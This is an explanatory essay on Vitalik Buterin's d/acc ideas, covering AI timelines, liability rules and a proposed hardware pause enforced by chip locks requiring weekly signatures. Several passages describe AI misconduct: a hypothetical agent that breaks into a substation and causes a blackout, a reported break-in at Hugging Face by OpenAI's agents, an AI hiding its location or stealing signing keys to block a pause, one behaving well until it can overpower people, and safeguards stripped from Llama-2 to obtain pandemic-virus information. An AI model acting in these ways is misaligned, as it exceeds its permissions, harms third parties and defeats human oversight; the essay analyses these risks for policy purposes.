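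Some researchers at King's College London favour a variety of AIs over a single one, according to the university's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*. They argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that competing AI systems could influence and correct one another without central control. If they are right, a consortium with only one AI would have a serious problem. But AIs can correct each other only while they remain fairly evenly matched, and Buterin doubted that they would. Even a stable balance would not have satisfied him, because humans could still end up as the pets of many AIs instead of one.

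### From tools to a merger

Buterin preferred AI that extends human thought. His first example was drawing software. The most prominent image generators took one instruction from a person and did the rest, but he wanted the artist and the program to improve a picture together. He told 80,000 Hours that when he used AI to make something specific, he often needed 20 rounds of erasing parts of the picture and asking the program to redraw them.

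Buterin also pointed to the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's work into parts, such as making plans, carrying them out and interpreting information from the outside world. Different people could give feedback between the parts. He thought this might make AI safer, because people who take part in every step have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the machine.

Someone working with a keyboard and mouse would still be much too slow to keep up with a superintelligence, so tools like these were only a beginning. In January 2025 Buterin restated the plan, which he said was far from original to him, in three stages:

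1. Today, developers build AI as tools and avoid highly autonomous agents.
2. Tomorrow, they use virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and myoelectrics, which pick up electrical signals from muscles, to tighten the feedback between people and AI.
3. Eventually, superintelligence is a tightly coupled combination of machines and people.

A brain-computer interface could shorten each exchange between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Buterin also considered improving the brain biologically and, as a later step, uploading minds to computers. He called uploading the ultimate d/acc for physical security because people could protect themselves by making backups.

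Part of the appeal was political, since Buterin wanted to give developers something profitable to build. AI safety campaigners mostly told them to stop, while e/acc told them that they were already heroes. He suggested in the interview that a large brain-computer industry would have reasons to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind. It would also have reasons to play down the dangers of its own products, which would read from and write to people's minds. Buterin therefore wanted a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role, and asked whether people would want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their minds.

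Wiblin thought merging was a false hope. Dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, too soon for brain-computer interfaces to catch up. He also doubted that the human part of a merged mind would contribute anything. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a plane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Businesses and countries that adopt AI to keep up with rivals would have the same reason to drop the human. The plan would therefore require a ban on AI that works without people, which he thought would be very hard to achieve.

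Buterin replied that flight is easier to specify than intelligence. Success in the human world often depends on politics, including deception and seeing through it, and people have evolved for that. He added that developers already build AI on human work, by training it on terabytes of text and video that people made. But this shows only that AI needed people to get started, and a finished system might no longer need them.

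Buterin conceded that competition might win in the long run. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which uploaded minds multiply until none can afford any leisure. Buterin feared that such a world might even select against consciousness, and said that if he lived there, he might leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light. He had already argued that the same kind of competition would put the human captains in *Star Trek* out of work. Merging with AI does not remove that competition unless someone restrains rivals who operate without humans.

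*Should The Future Be Human?* adds a historical objection to the idea that people and AI will merge by default. People have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops. Surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. Merging with AI would also take much more than an interface that lets someone do sums by thought. Buterin's proposal did not depend on merging happening by default, because he wanted developers to pursue it deliberately, but the examples suggest that people usually prefer tools they can put down.

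Nielsen was more worried about who would make the tools. He thought technology gives toolmakers control over everyone else, even when the code is open. He could in principle modify his own browser, but in practice he had to accept what he was given, because very few people have the skill and resources to change such software. A superintelligence might rewrite the browser for him, but he expected this to restore only some of the lost control, since saying exactly what you want is also a rare skill, as film directors know. The problem would be much worse with a device in the brain, and Nielsen later warned that companies or regulators might use one to reshape people's thoughts. This is a serious objection to merging with AI to keep one's independence, and open-source code answers only part of it.

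### Recipes for ruin

The day after he published his notes on Buterin's essay, Nielsen added what he called his one major concern, that d/acc does not explain how to avoid discovering recipes for ruin, trivially easy technologies that could destroy civilisation. D/acc seemed very sensible to him if no such recipes exist, and a good start if they do. But he thought ignorance was probably the only sensible way to govern them, and a movement that wants to speed up technology is poorly placed to preserve ignorance.

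A year later Nielsen defined a recipe for ruin more precisely, as one that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow. Whether something counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on the state of the world. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and the danger of long-range missiles depends on whether someone builds an effective shield before or after many countries have them. This part of his account supports d/acc, because developing protection early can stop a technology from becoming a recipe for ruin.

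But Nielsen also described "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what protections people had built. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he found this implausible. He worried more about self-replicating machines that spread across the planet. He argued that something similar had happened twice before, at the origin of life and when early organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen. Suppressing the research that leads to a dominant recipe might be the only way to stop it.

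Nielsen expected superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes, even if it obeyed every order, because someone could order it to find one. He did not think merging with AI would be enough, because the danger comes from the power that greater intelligence gives, and an enhanced human could misuse that power as easily as a machine could.

He supported part of this with an experiment by Kevin Esvelt's group, which asked participants to use two versions of the model Llama-2-70B to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The original version usually refused. A version altered to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen acknowledged that the participants could have found this information in other ways, perhaps more slowly. The experiment is good evidence that people can remove the safeguards from open models, but it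 does not show that a recipe for ruin exists.

Nielsen admitted that he relied largely on intuition for this. He suspected that physicists and chemists find such recipes easier to believe in than economists do, because they have a better sense of how much about the physical world remains undiscovered. Before 1945, an atomic bomb seemed absurd to Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and called the project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done". Detailed evidence is also hard to provide, because a path to catastrophe that a human can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find, and most people who think of one are sensibly reluctant to publish it.

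Nielsen proposed replacing simple acceleration with "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with capability, including the kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to supply. He also wanted people to explore "provably beneficial surveillance", monitoring that could prevent a catastrophe while respecting liberal values. One of his examples was DNA synthesis. Companies that do about 80% of this work check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens, but customers can easily evade the check. Under one proposal, companies would also keep encrypted records of their orders. If a new pandemic pathogen appeared, an outside authority could provide a key that reveals who ordered its DNA, much as a court issues a search warrant.

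This is close to what Buterin hopes to do with cryptography, which can let people prove they are trustworthy without revealing who they are. But the record would help investigators only after someone had released the germ, and a dominant recipe might leave no time for an investigation. Surveillance can prevent a disaster only if the watchers recognise the threat. Nielsen imagined a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project. The visitor could tell from the secrecy and scale that something important was going on, but nineteenth-century physics would not explain why anyone wanted so much uranium. Human inspectors might understand just as little of what a superintelligence was doing.

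## Short timelines and the case for liability

Most of what Buterin recommended in 2023 takes time. Builders have to fit air filters into existing buildings, programmers have to replace insecure software, and brain-computer interfaces have hardly begun. The criticism he found most compelling came from people working on AI safety who thought there might not be enough time. As he summarised it in *d/acc: one year later*, their argument was that people could concentrate on building good things if strong AI were half a century away, but artificial general intelligence looks about three years away and superintelligence another three after that. In their view, somebody therefore also has to slow down the dangerous things, which means passing regulations strong enough to upset powerful people.

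These critics agreed with Buterin that AI is an exception but complained that he had not acted on it. He largely accepted this, describing what his first essay said about slowing AI as "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence". He then asked what regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", the one that least suits his own preferences, where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

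### How soon Buterin expects superintelligence

At the end of the same essay, Buterin wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty, without saying that he believed the shorter timeline. He illustrated the disagreement with a chart of people's forecasts from Zuzalu, a 2023 gathering in Montenegro.

In July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin said he had "longer-than-2027" timelines but declined to argue for them. He noted that the length of tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling roughly every seven months, and that if this continued without limit, AI would be able to do the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s. He also described a common reason for expecting a longer wait, which is that today's models may only recombine patterns they have seen, while original thought may need techniques that nobody knows how to start developing. That argument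 has since become harder to make. In a November 2026 essay, Buterin contrasted the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that is now proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859.

Buterin's fullest statement came in July 2026, after the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, published Plan A, a proposal that Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. He was struck by how differently the plan's supporters and critics saw the speed of AI. Plan A projected some kind of superintelligence by 2040 unless people made a herculean effort to prevent it. Critics called the plan a threat to freedom and naive about human cooperation, but they didn't think it was naive to assume that superintelligence would go well by default. Buterin thought the critics' position made complete sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence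 is possible by 2030.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, warned of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He added that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog *the singularity is nearer*, draws on experience of making hardware to respond that suppliers ship the wrong part, a chip takes three months to make, and no amount of intelligence makes a cargo boat from China go faster. These delays are a good reason to expect robots and factories to spread slowly, but a weaker reason to expect software to improve slowly.

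Buterin said that he would join the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. He had no idea which was true. He thought work on d/acc was worth doing in either case, but he saw no similar way to avoid choosing whether to slow AI down. He therefore suggested that both sides agree in advance on triggers, such as super-pandemics or unemployment above 25%. If enough of these happened within some period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause. Both sides could sign, since the sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and the worriers expect that they will.

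The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the post at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, liked the idea in theory but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it. People have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI. The choice of triggers is also a problem. A super-pandemic would be a very late warning, and mass unemployment might not come until after a dangerous system had appeared in a laboratory, because employers adopt new technology slowly.

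By November 2026 Buterin was still undecided between two schools of thought. One expects a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and the other thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He called anyone with more than medium confidence about where things are heading "totally crazy". Over two years, he had gone from answering short timelines as a hypothetical, to mildly disagreeing with them as a forecast, to considering them one of two possibilities he could not choose between.

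### What the measurements can settle

The trend Buterin cited comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group records how long human experts take to complete tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this "time horizon" was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

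A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, or about 35,000 times GPT-5's horizon. Reaching that length would take roughly 15 more doublings (2¹⁵ is 32,768). At seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in mid-2034, which agrees with Buterin's estimate. But METR (2026) found in a January update that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, AI would reach it around the start of 2031.

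Progress in 2026 has been closer to the faster figure, or beyond it. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the leading model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a newer model was already at about 12 hours by early March. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, its researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the skills AI systems need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

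Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not show when AI could do a whole career. The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and METR says it is not the length of time an AI can act alone. Most of the tasks involve software, and each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can score. METR also excludes long jobs that people could easily split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and few 80,000-hour careers are a single task that can't be divided.

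Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth across the easier range makes progress look faster than it was.

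Tests of ordinary work also give some support to the slower view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In the same month, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. A five-year timeline seems more plausible than it did in January 2025, but the evidence does not rule out a slower one. Someone in Buterin's position would want rules that are useful in either case.

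### Two doubts about regulation

Before proposing anything, Buterin gave two reasons to be wary of AI laws. One was that legislators fit them too closely to the present. His example was SB-1047, the main AI bill of 2024, which failed in California. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model with further training). The bill would have required developers to test these models for safety before release and made developers liable if they took too little care.

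Many opponents called the bill a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's open model Llama 3 probably fell below them. He came to see the thresholds as the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its v3 model, which was among the best of its time, for $6 million, about a seventeenth of the bill's training-cost threshold. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs from training to inference, the computing a model does each time it answers, so a threshold based on training cost would miss abilities that come from spending on inference. Legislators could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, but METR's difficulty with long tasks suggests this would be hard to measure.

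Buterin's other doubt was that a strict law might not cover the most dangerous projects. He considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and a government that regulates AI will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

Buterin judged possible rules against both doubts. Liability, which lets people sue whoever is legally responsible for harming them, handles the first doubt well because it sets no limit on cost or computing power and applies to any method of building AI, including methods nobody has invented yet. Buterin conceded that it does nothing about the second, because armies and other powerful actors can put themselves above the law.

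### Who should pay

The effect of a liability rule depends on who has to pay. Suppose a small food distributor uses an AI agent to reduce the electricity bill for its cold stores. It rents the agent from a cloud company, which built it on another company's model. The agent finds that it can get cheaper power by altering the readings at a nearby substation. It finds the substation's control computer online, logs in with the factory password, which the owner never changed, and causes a blackout that does $300 million of damage. The distributor is worth $5 million, the cloud company $200 million, the substation's owner $1 billion and the model's developer $50 billion. A court might divide the damages among them, but the effect of each rule is easier to see if one company has to pay everything.

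Buterin thought that putting liability on users, in this case the distributor, gives the best incentives, because the user decides how a model is used and the developer often cannot foresee it. He also expected this to have fewer harmful side effects than rules aimed at companies further up the chain, which might respond by closing their source code, checking customers' identities, spying on them or shutting out whole regions.

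User liability also favours what Buterin calls "mecha suits for the human mind" over self-sustaining forms of intelligent life. A user who is liable for what an AI does will want one that keeps checking what they intend. Such an AI should not cause a catastrophe unless its user wants one. An agent that runs alone for days can do things its user did not expect and could be sued for. If the distributor had rented a tool that asked permission before logging in to an unfamiliar computer, someone could have refused.

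The distributor has only $5 million, so the victims never receive the other $295 million. This also weakens the distributor's incentive to take care. If leaving the agent unattended saves the distributor $200,000 a year and carries a one in a thousand yearly chance of the blackout, the expected damage is $300,000 a year, and the agent costs society more than it saves. But the distributor can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it will keep the agent.

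Buterin thought people could exaggerate this problem. Even if some users are too small to sue, the average customer of an AI company is not, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court. This is a good reply for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for catastrophes, where the damage can exceed what almost any customer owns. A law could require users of autonomous agents to buy insurance, as many countries require of drivers, but an insurer covering the full $300 million would charge the distributor more than the agent saves. Buterin accepted that somebody with more resources than the user also needs a reason to take care.

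The deployer is the cloud company that offers the AI as a service. It could pay two thirds of the damage. It could also have prevented the accident by stopping its agents from connecting to strangers' computers, and would probably do so if it were liable. It might also start investigating its customers, a side effect Buterin wanted to avoid. The rule fails if the distributor downloads a model with open weights and runs it on its own machines, because then there is no separate deployer. Buterin thought this was manageable. He wrote that the most powerful models would probably be closed, and that if they turned out to be open, deployer liability would be of little use but would do little harm.

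The model's developer can pay for all the damage, and it has the most influence over how the model behaves. It could train the model to respect other people's systems and test whether it does. But it may never have heard of the distributor, and it might respond to the risk by refusing to serve small businesses. If the weights are open, anyone can undo its precautions, though Buterin noted that this usually takes some fine-tuning, which he called a speed bump.

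Buterin defended both deployer and developer liability as a tax on control. Under this principle, people may build things they don't control, but the law can require those who keep control to use some of it, say 20%, for public purposes. This seems fair, since a programmer who gave away the code years ago would not be liable. But a developer could also avoid the tax by releasing the weights of a dangerous model and saying that it no longer controls what happens, even though nobody can reverse the release. The principle therefore suits ordinary software better than it suits the AI systems for which he wanted an exception.

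**Owners of hijacked equipment.** Buterin thought people had neglected a fourth possibility, making the owners or operators of equipment liable when an AI takes it over to do something catastrophic. In the example, the substation's owner pays the whole $300 million. Changing the password would have cost it almost nothing, so next time it would do so. The same precaution would also keep out human criminals and AIs built in countries where no court can reach the developer. Buterin called the idea very friendly to d/acc because it gives people a financial reason to protect the computers and laboratories that an attacker would need.

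The rule is harsh, because the owner is also a victim of the break-in. It makes sense if the owner was careless, but an agent might use a flaw no one knew about, and then the owner could have done little. A village clinic or a small water company could not pay and might not be able to afford better security. Owners who fear a huge bill also have a reason to hide break-ins. The rule doesn't help if an AI does damage by persuading people rather than taking over machines. Buterin thought liability could encourage defences there too, and cited Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising. But he warned against applying it everywhere, since small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits.

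Liability works only if there are still victims to sue, courts to hear them and money to pay them, so it offers no remedy for the disaster Buterin fears most, which is extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He treats AI differently because some mistakes may be irreversible. Liability can still help if large failures resemble smaller ones, because companies that pay for small blackouts will fix faults that could later cause something worse. It would not help against an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people. Buterin called liability a stopgap and said he would choose the soft pause if he became convinced the world needed something more "muscular".

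### What legislators and prosecutors did instead

Six months later, in *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin no longer included liability among his recommendations. He supported rules that make AI laboratories more transparent, and thought the least intrusive way to slow risky AI was probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He was also glad that a proposed ten-year ban on American states regulating AI had failed.

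States then chose transparency too. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

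These laws work differently from liability. If the invented blackout counted as a serious incident, the developer would have to report it to the authorities within days, and other substations might learn to change their passwords. The victims would get no compensation from the report, though their lawyers might find it useful. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers. The law would not cover a small firm that trained a powerful model cheaply, much as SB-1047 would not have covered DeepSeek v3. The timing gives some support to the people who told Buterin to hurry, because the first Illinois audits will come three years after his January 2025 essay, about when those people expected artificial general intelligence.

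California's lawsuit against OpenAI matches his argument more closely. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over a break-in that the company's agents had carried out at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). California is trying to hold a developer responsible under existing law, without waiting for legislators to define a dangerous model.

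OpenAI was testing the agents itself, so it was the user, deployer and developer at once. Buterin's question of which of the three should pay doesn't arise, nor does the problem of a user with no money. But his hope that customers would demand safer products doesn't apply, because the agents had no customers. Liability for owners of hijacked equipment would look especially harsh here. The agents broke into Hugging Face, and if they had used its computers to cause a catastrophe, that rule would have made Hugging Face liable.

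## The proposed pause on industrial AI hardware

Buterin proposed the soft pause as a fallback in case liability proved too weak. It would cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one to two years, at a time when AI was becoming dangerous. He wanted governments to have the means to make this cut, but did not ask them to make it immediately.

In his view, a year or two matters because people work differently in an emergency, and a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gave no example, and Covid only partly supports the claim. Companies developed vaccines within a year, but the World Health Organization was slow to accept airborne spread. Extra time would help more with work that people already know how to do, such as installing air filters or replacing insecure software, than with a problem nobody can yet solve, such as giving an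 AI a dependable goal of protecting humans.

### How the lock would work

Governments could prepare for a pause by making owners register their AI hardware and by checking where it is. Buterin mentioned proposals of this kind, but officials would still have to order each owner to shut down, and they could make exceptions for owners they liked. His more advanced version puts the off switch inside the machine. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, though not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that works as a lock. The lock depends on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An ordinary week would go like this:

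1. Three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each sign a permission for AI hardware to run for another week.
2. Owners download the three signatures and pass them to their machines.
3. The lock in each machine checks all three and lets the machine carry on.
4. If any signature is missing when the old permission runs out, the machine stops.

A pause therefore begins when one of the three bodies stops signing. Nobody has to send a shutdown command, which an AI or its owner might block. An AI that attacked one of the bodies would risk switching off its own hardware. It would have to obtain all three keys or defeat the locks to keep running against the bodies' wishes.

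The permission does not name a particular machine, so signatures that unlock one machine unlock all of them. Buterin suggested that the lock could optionally also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would prevent the three bodies from secretly passing their signatures to a favoured customer during a pause, because the signatures would work only once they were public and everyone could use them.

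This design makes favouritism hard, but it also prevents the bodies from stopping one reckless laboratory or sparing a hospital. They could not choose a 50% cut either, because the size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's compute had locks. A body that changed its mind just after signing would have to wait a week for the machines to stop, which is about 19 years of thinking at the thousandfold speed Buterin imagined in 2023. Daily signatures would shorten the wait but give each body seven times as many deadlines it could miss.

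### Why Buterin preferred it to other controls

Buterin thought the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a crisis came. He also saw the scheme's limits as a strength. If governments leave out laptops and settle for cutting available computing power by 90 to 99%, they don't have to put spy chips in people's homes or force small countries to take part. He expected people to resist extending the lock to consumer devices because going online once a week for a signature would be annoying. The annoyance is a modest protection, since people already put up with plenty of software that stops working offline.

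He also expected a limit on hardware to stay useful longer than the cost thresholds in California's SB-1047 bill, which had quickly gone out of date. Over several generations of AI, quality has depended heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach. He wrote that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether a runaway superintelligence won or lost a fast fight against the people trying to stop it. His example of DeepSeek weakens this argument slightly, because the company replaced some compute with ingenuity, and others could do the same during a pause.

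Much of the interest in regulating hardware has focused on export controls, which rest on trusting one's own side but not the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China sign a protocol limiting how many machines it could run. Buterin thought this might combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. If people have to accept limits, he preferred limits that apply equally to everyone, even though these would require difficult cooperation between countries.

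### How far a cut would set AI back

Buterin did not calculate how much progress a pause would undo, but a rough estimate is possible. If compute doubles every *D* months and the pause removes a fraction *c* of it, the setback is log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) × *D* months. A 90% cut undoes about 3.3 doublings, and a 99% cut undoes about 6.6. The table shows the setback in months for three assumed doubling times.

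| Compute doubles every | Setback from a 90% cut | Setback from a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |

These are setbacks in compute. AI itself would be set back less, because developers would still have their trained models and the methods they had learned. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a pause would do more to prevent a stronger successor than to disable an existing dangerous model. The pause would still weaken the existing model, because a tenth of the compute can run only about a tenth as many copies.

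Governments would have to start requiring locks early, because chips that already exist have none. Suppose every new industrial AI chip had a lock from a certain day, and owners kept all their older chips running. A pause would leave only the older chips, so compute would fall back to its level on that day. The bodies could not make a 90% cut until total compute had grown tenfold, which would take 20 months if it doubled every six months and 40 months if it doubled every year.

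The delay before most compute can be locked is a problem if superintelligence arrives soon. If it arrived in January 2030, five years after Buterin's essay, and compute doubled every year, factories would have to start fitting locks by about September 2026 for a 90% cut in compute to be possible by then. Faster growth would shrink the share of compute without locks more quickly, but it would probably also bring the danger closer. Governments could shorten the wait by registering older chips and ordering their owners to switch them off, though this would bring back the official discretion that the locks avoid.

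### Accidents and vetoes

Buterin also did not calculate the risk that requiring all three signatures would stop the hardware by accident. Suppose each body accidentally fails to sign in 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 19 years, because of a strike, a software fault or a lost key. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three bodies meet every deadline in a year is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 0.855, so the chance of at least one unwanted stop is about 14% a year. For that chance to fall to 1%, each body could miss a deadline only about once in 300 years.

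A rule of two signatures out of three would nearly remove the problem. Two bodies would have to fail in the same week, and on the same assumptions the chance of that is about 0.016% a year, or one in 6,400. But two bodies could also keep every machine running over the third's objection, even if the third was the body without military ties and had seen a danger the others missed. An AI trying to prevent a pause would also need to steal only two keys instead of three.

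A grace period looks better. If each signature lasted two weeks and the bodies still signed every week, a single missed deadline would do no harm. An accidental stop would require the same body to miss two deadlines in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.015% a year. Every body would keep its veto, but a deliberate pause could take two weeks to begin. That figure is also based on independent failures, whereas a fire or a court order that stops a body signing one week may well stop it the next.

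Some stops would be deliberate but have nothing to do with safety. Each body could halt industrial AI worldwide, so a government with influence over one of them could threaten a halt during a dispute over trade or territory. The threat would become more powerful as hospitals and banks came to rely on AI. Requiring only two signatures would make such threats harder to carry out, but it would also make a justified pause harder. Buterin did not say which bodies he had in mind. The choice matters because they need to be independent enough to resist pressure and trusted enough that countries will give them this power.

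### Cheating

When Buterin published the idea, one reader called it naive because nobody would use military force to make countries comply. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, according to Coinlive, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult and that this one is easier than other pauses. The important decisions come when manufacturers install the locks, before the dangerous period. Cheating later would require making new hardware, which takes months of preparation, rather than secretly flipping a few switches.

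This is a good answer to quiet cheating by a company, but it is weaker against a country that openly refuses to install the locks, which was closer to the reader's concern. Months of preparation also hinder someone less if they start before the pause. The scheme would therefore need inspectors in chip factories from the beginning, as well as random checks on machines. Owners might also tamper with locks, hide hardware or link many consumer devices together. The pause could still work despite some cheating, as long as the cheats end up with a small share of the computing power that the rest of the world has given up.

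Scott Alexander pointed out in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, which would be a large obstacle to cheating. He named Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. Inspectors could watch so few sites, but the scheme would need the consent of the governments involved. If China kept its factories out, a pause would stop American AI but not Chinese AI.

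### Better algorithms and the restart

Researchers could still find more efficient methods during a hardware pause. If these halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, researchers would need an eighth as much after two years. That would nearly cancel a 90% cut in compute, but not a 99% cut. Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

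Because the scheme exempts laptops, it would also gradually lose its effect on any given kind of AI. Buterin estimated that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

The restart could be dangerous too. If factories kept producing chips and the total stock doubled each year, then after a two-year pause at 10%, the world would switch on four times the compute it had at the start. The compute in use would jump fortyfold in a single week, and developers would have two years of new ideas to try with it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions that Tom Davidson and Curt Tigges raised this worry, known as a compute overhang, about a different plan for slowing AI. Buyers might order fewer chips during a pause because they could not use them, but they might also stockpile them for the restart. The bodies could avoid a jump by unlocking machines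 in batches, but they would need separate signatures for separate groups of machines, which Buterin had ruled out because they make it easy to exempt a friend.

### Recognising the moment

Buterin imagined a pause that would begin after warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that could lead to catastrophe. Someone would have to decide which signs were serious enough. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of behaviour he described, but it is hard to imagine an international body switching off nearly all industrial AI in response. The damage was limited, and a pause would have disrupted everyone who used AI running in a data centre that week.

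The machines would stop unless all three bodies signed every week, which favours safety if a body fails to act. But signing would soon become routine, and a body that refused would have to defend its decision to the whole world. Stopping will also become more disruptive as people rely on AI more, so the bodies would want stronger evidence each year. An AI that behaved well until it could win would give them none. The bodies would be less likely to hesitate if they agreed in advance on what should trigger a pause, as Buterin suggested in 2026.

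### From an emergency brake to a treaty

By July 2025, Buterin wanted to delay superintelligence by more than one or two years, and he recommended a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He wrote in *My response to AI 2027* that superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. Unlike an emergency pause, a treaty could slow AI steadily over such a period. He did not detail the terms, but insisted that armies must not be exempt.

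He also gave a new argument for the treaty, which was that money spent on defence would make it easier to verify. Protecting critical computers from hacking requires hardware that can be checked for hidden changes, and he cited a project called IRIS as an early attempt to provide it. Treaty inspectors would need much the same technology to confirm that a chip was what its maker claimed. The defensive work would be useful even if countries never signed a treaty.

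But a pause could also weaken defence. Much of the July essay depends on defenders having AI almost as strong as the attacker's, and a pause would take away most of the defenders' compute too. If the dangerous AI was running on machines covered by the scheme, everyone would lose about the same share of compute and the balance might hold. If it had already moved to machines outside the scheme, the pause would mainly weaken the people trying to stop it. The signing bodies would need to know where the AI was before they stopped signing, and a capable AI would have good reason to hide its location.

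### The data-centre moratorium

In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Buterin replied on X that it would be better to build a pause button, the ability to cut compute by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute (Basu, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). He also wanted the debate to separate huge data centres from small or decentralised systems. He thought limits on the huge ones could slow AI more safely without holding back smaller projects. *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (ChainCatcher, 2025) reported the same preference and added that he argued for more decentralised development.

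A moratorium on new data centres stops compute from growing, at least in the country that adopts it, but it does not undo earlier doublings. If a dangerous AI appeared in an existing data centre, a moratorium would not stop it. A pause button would, but it requires new chips and an international agreement, while a legislature can pass a moratorium on its own. A moratorium also addresses complaints unrelated to superintelligence, such as rising electricity bills, which a pause button reserved for emergencies would not affect. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium, Ocasio-Cortez mentioned electricity bills, surveillance and sexual images made with AI, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office.

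Experience in 2026 gives some support to Buterin's doubts. According to Brookings' *data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, moratoriums have succeeded mostly at the local level, although New York became the first state to impose one, and they will not slow the national momentum of projects already under way. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) also thought, in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, that people can stop AI, but only by targeting the chips.

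Buterin preferred a pause button, but Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* in November 2026 that he also backed slowing the race to build data centres now. A few weeks later he was recommending public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. The soft pause would need cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Public access to models fits less well with the pause, because anyone could run a strong open model on computing power that the pause doesn't restrict, which would help attackers as well as defenders.

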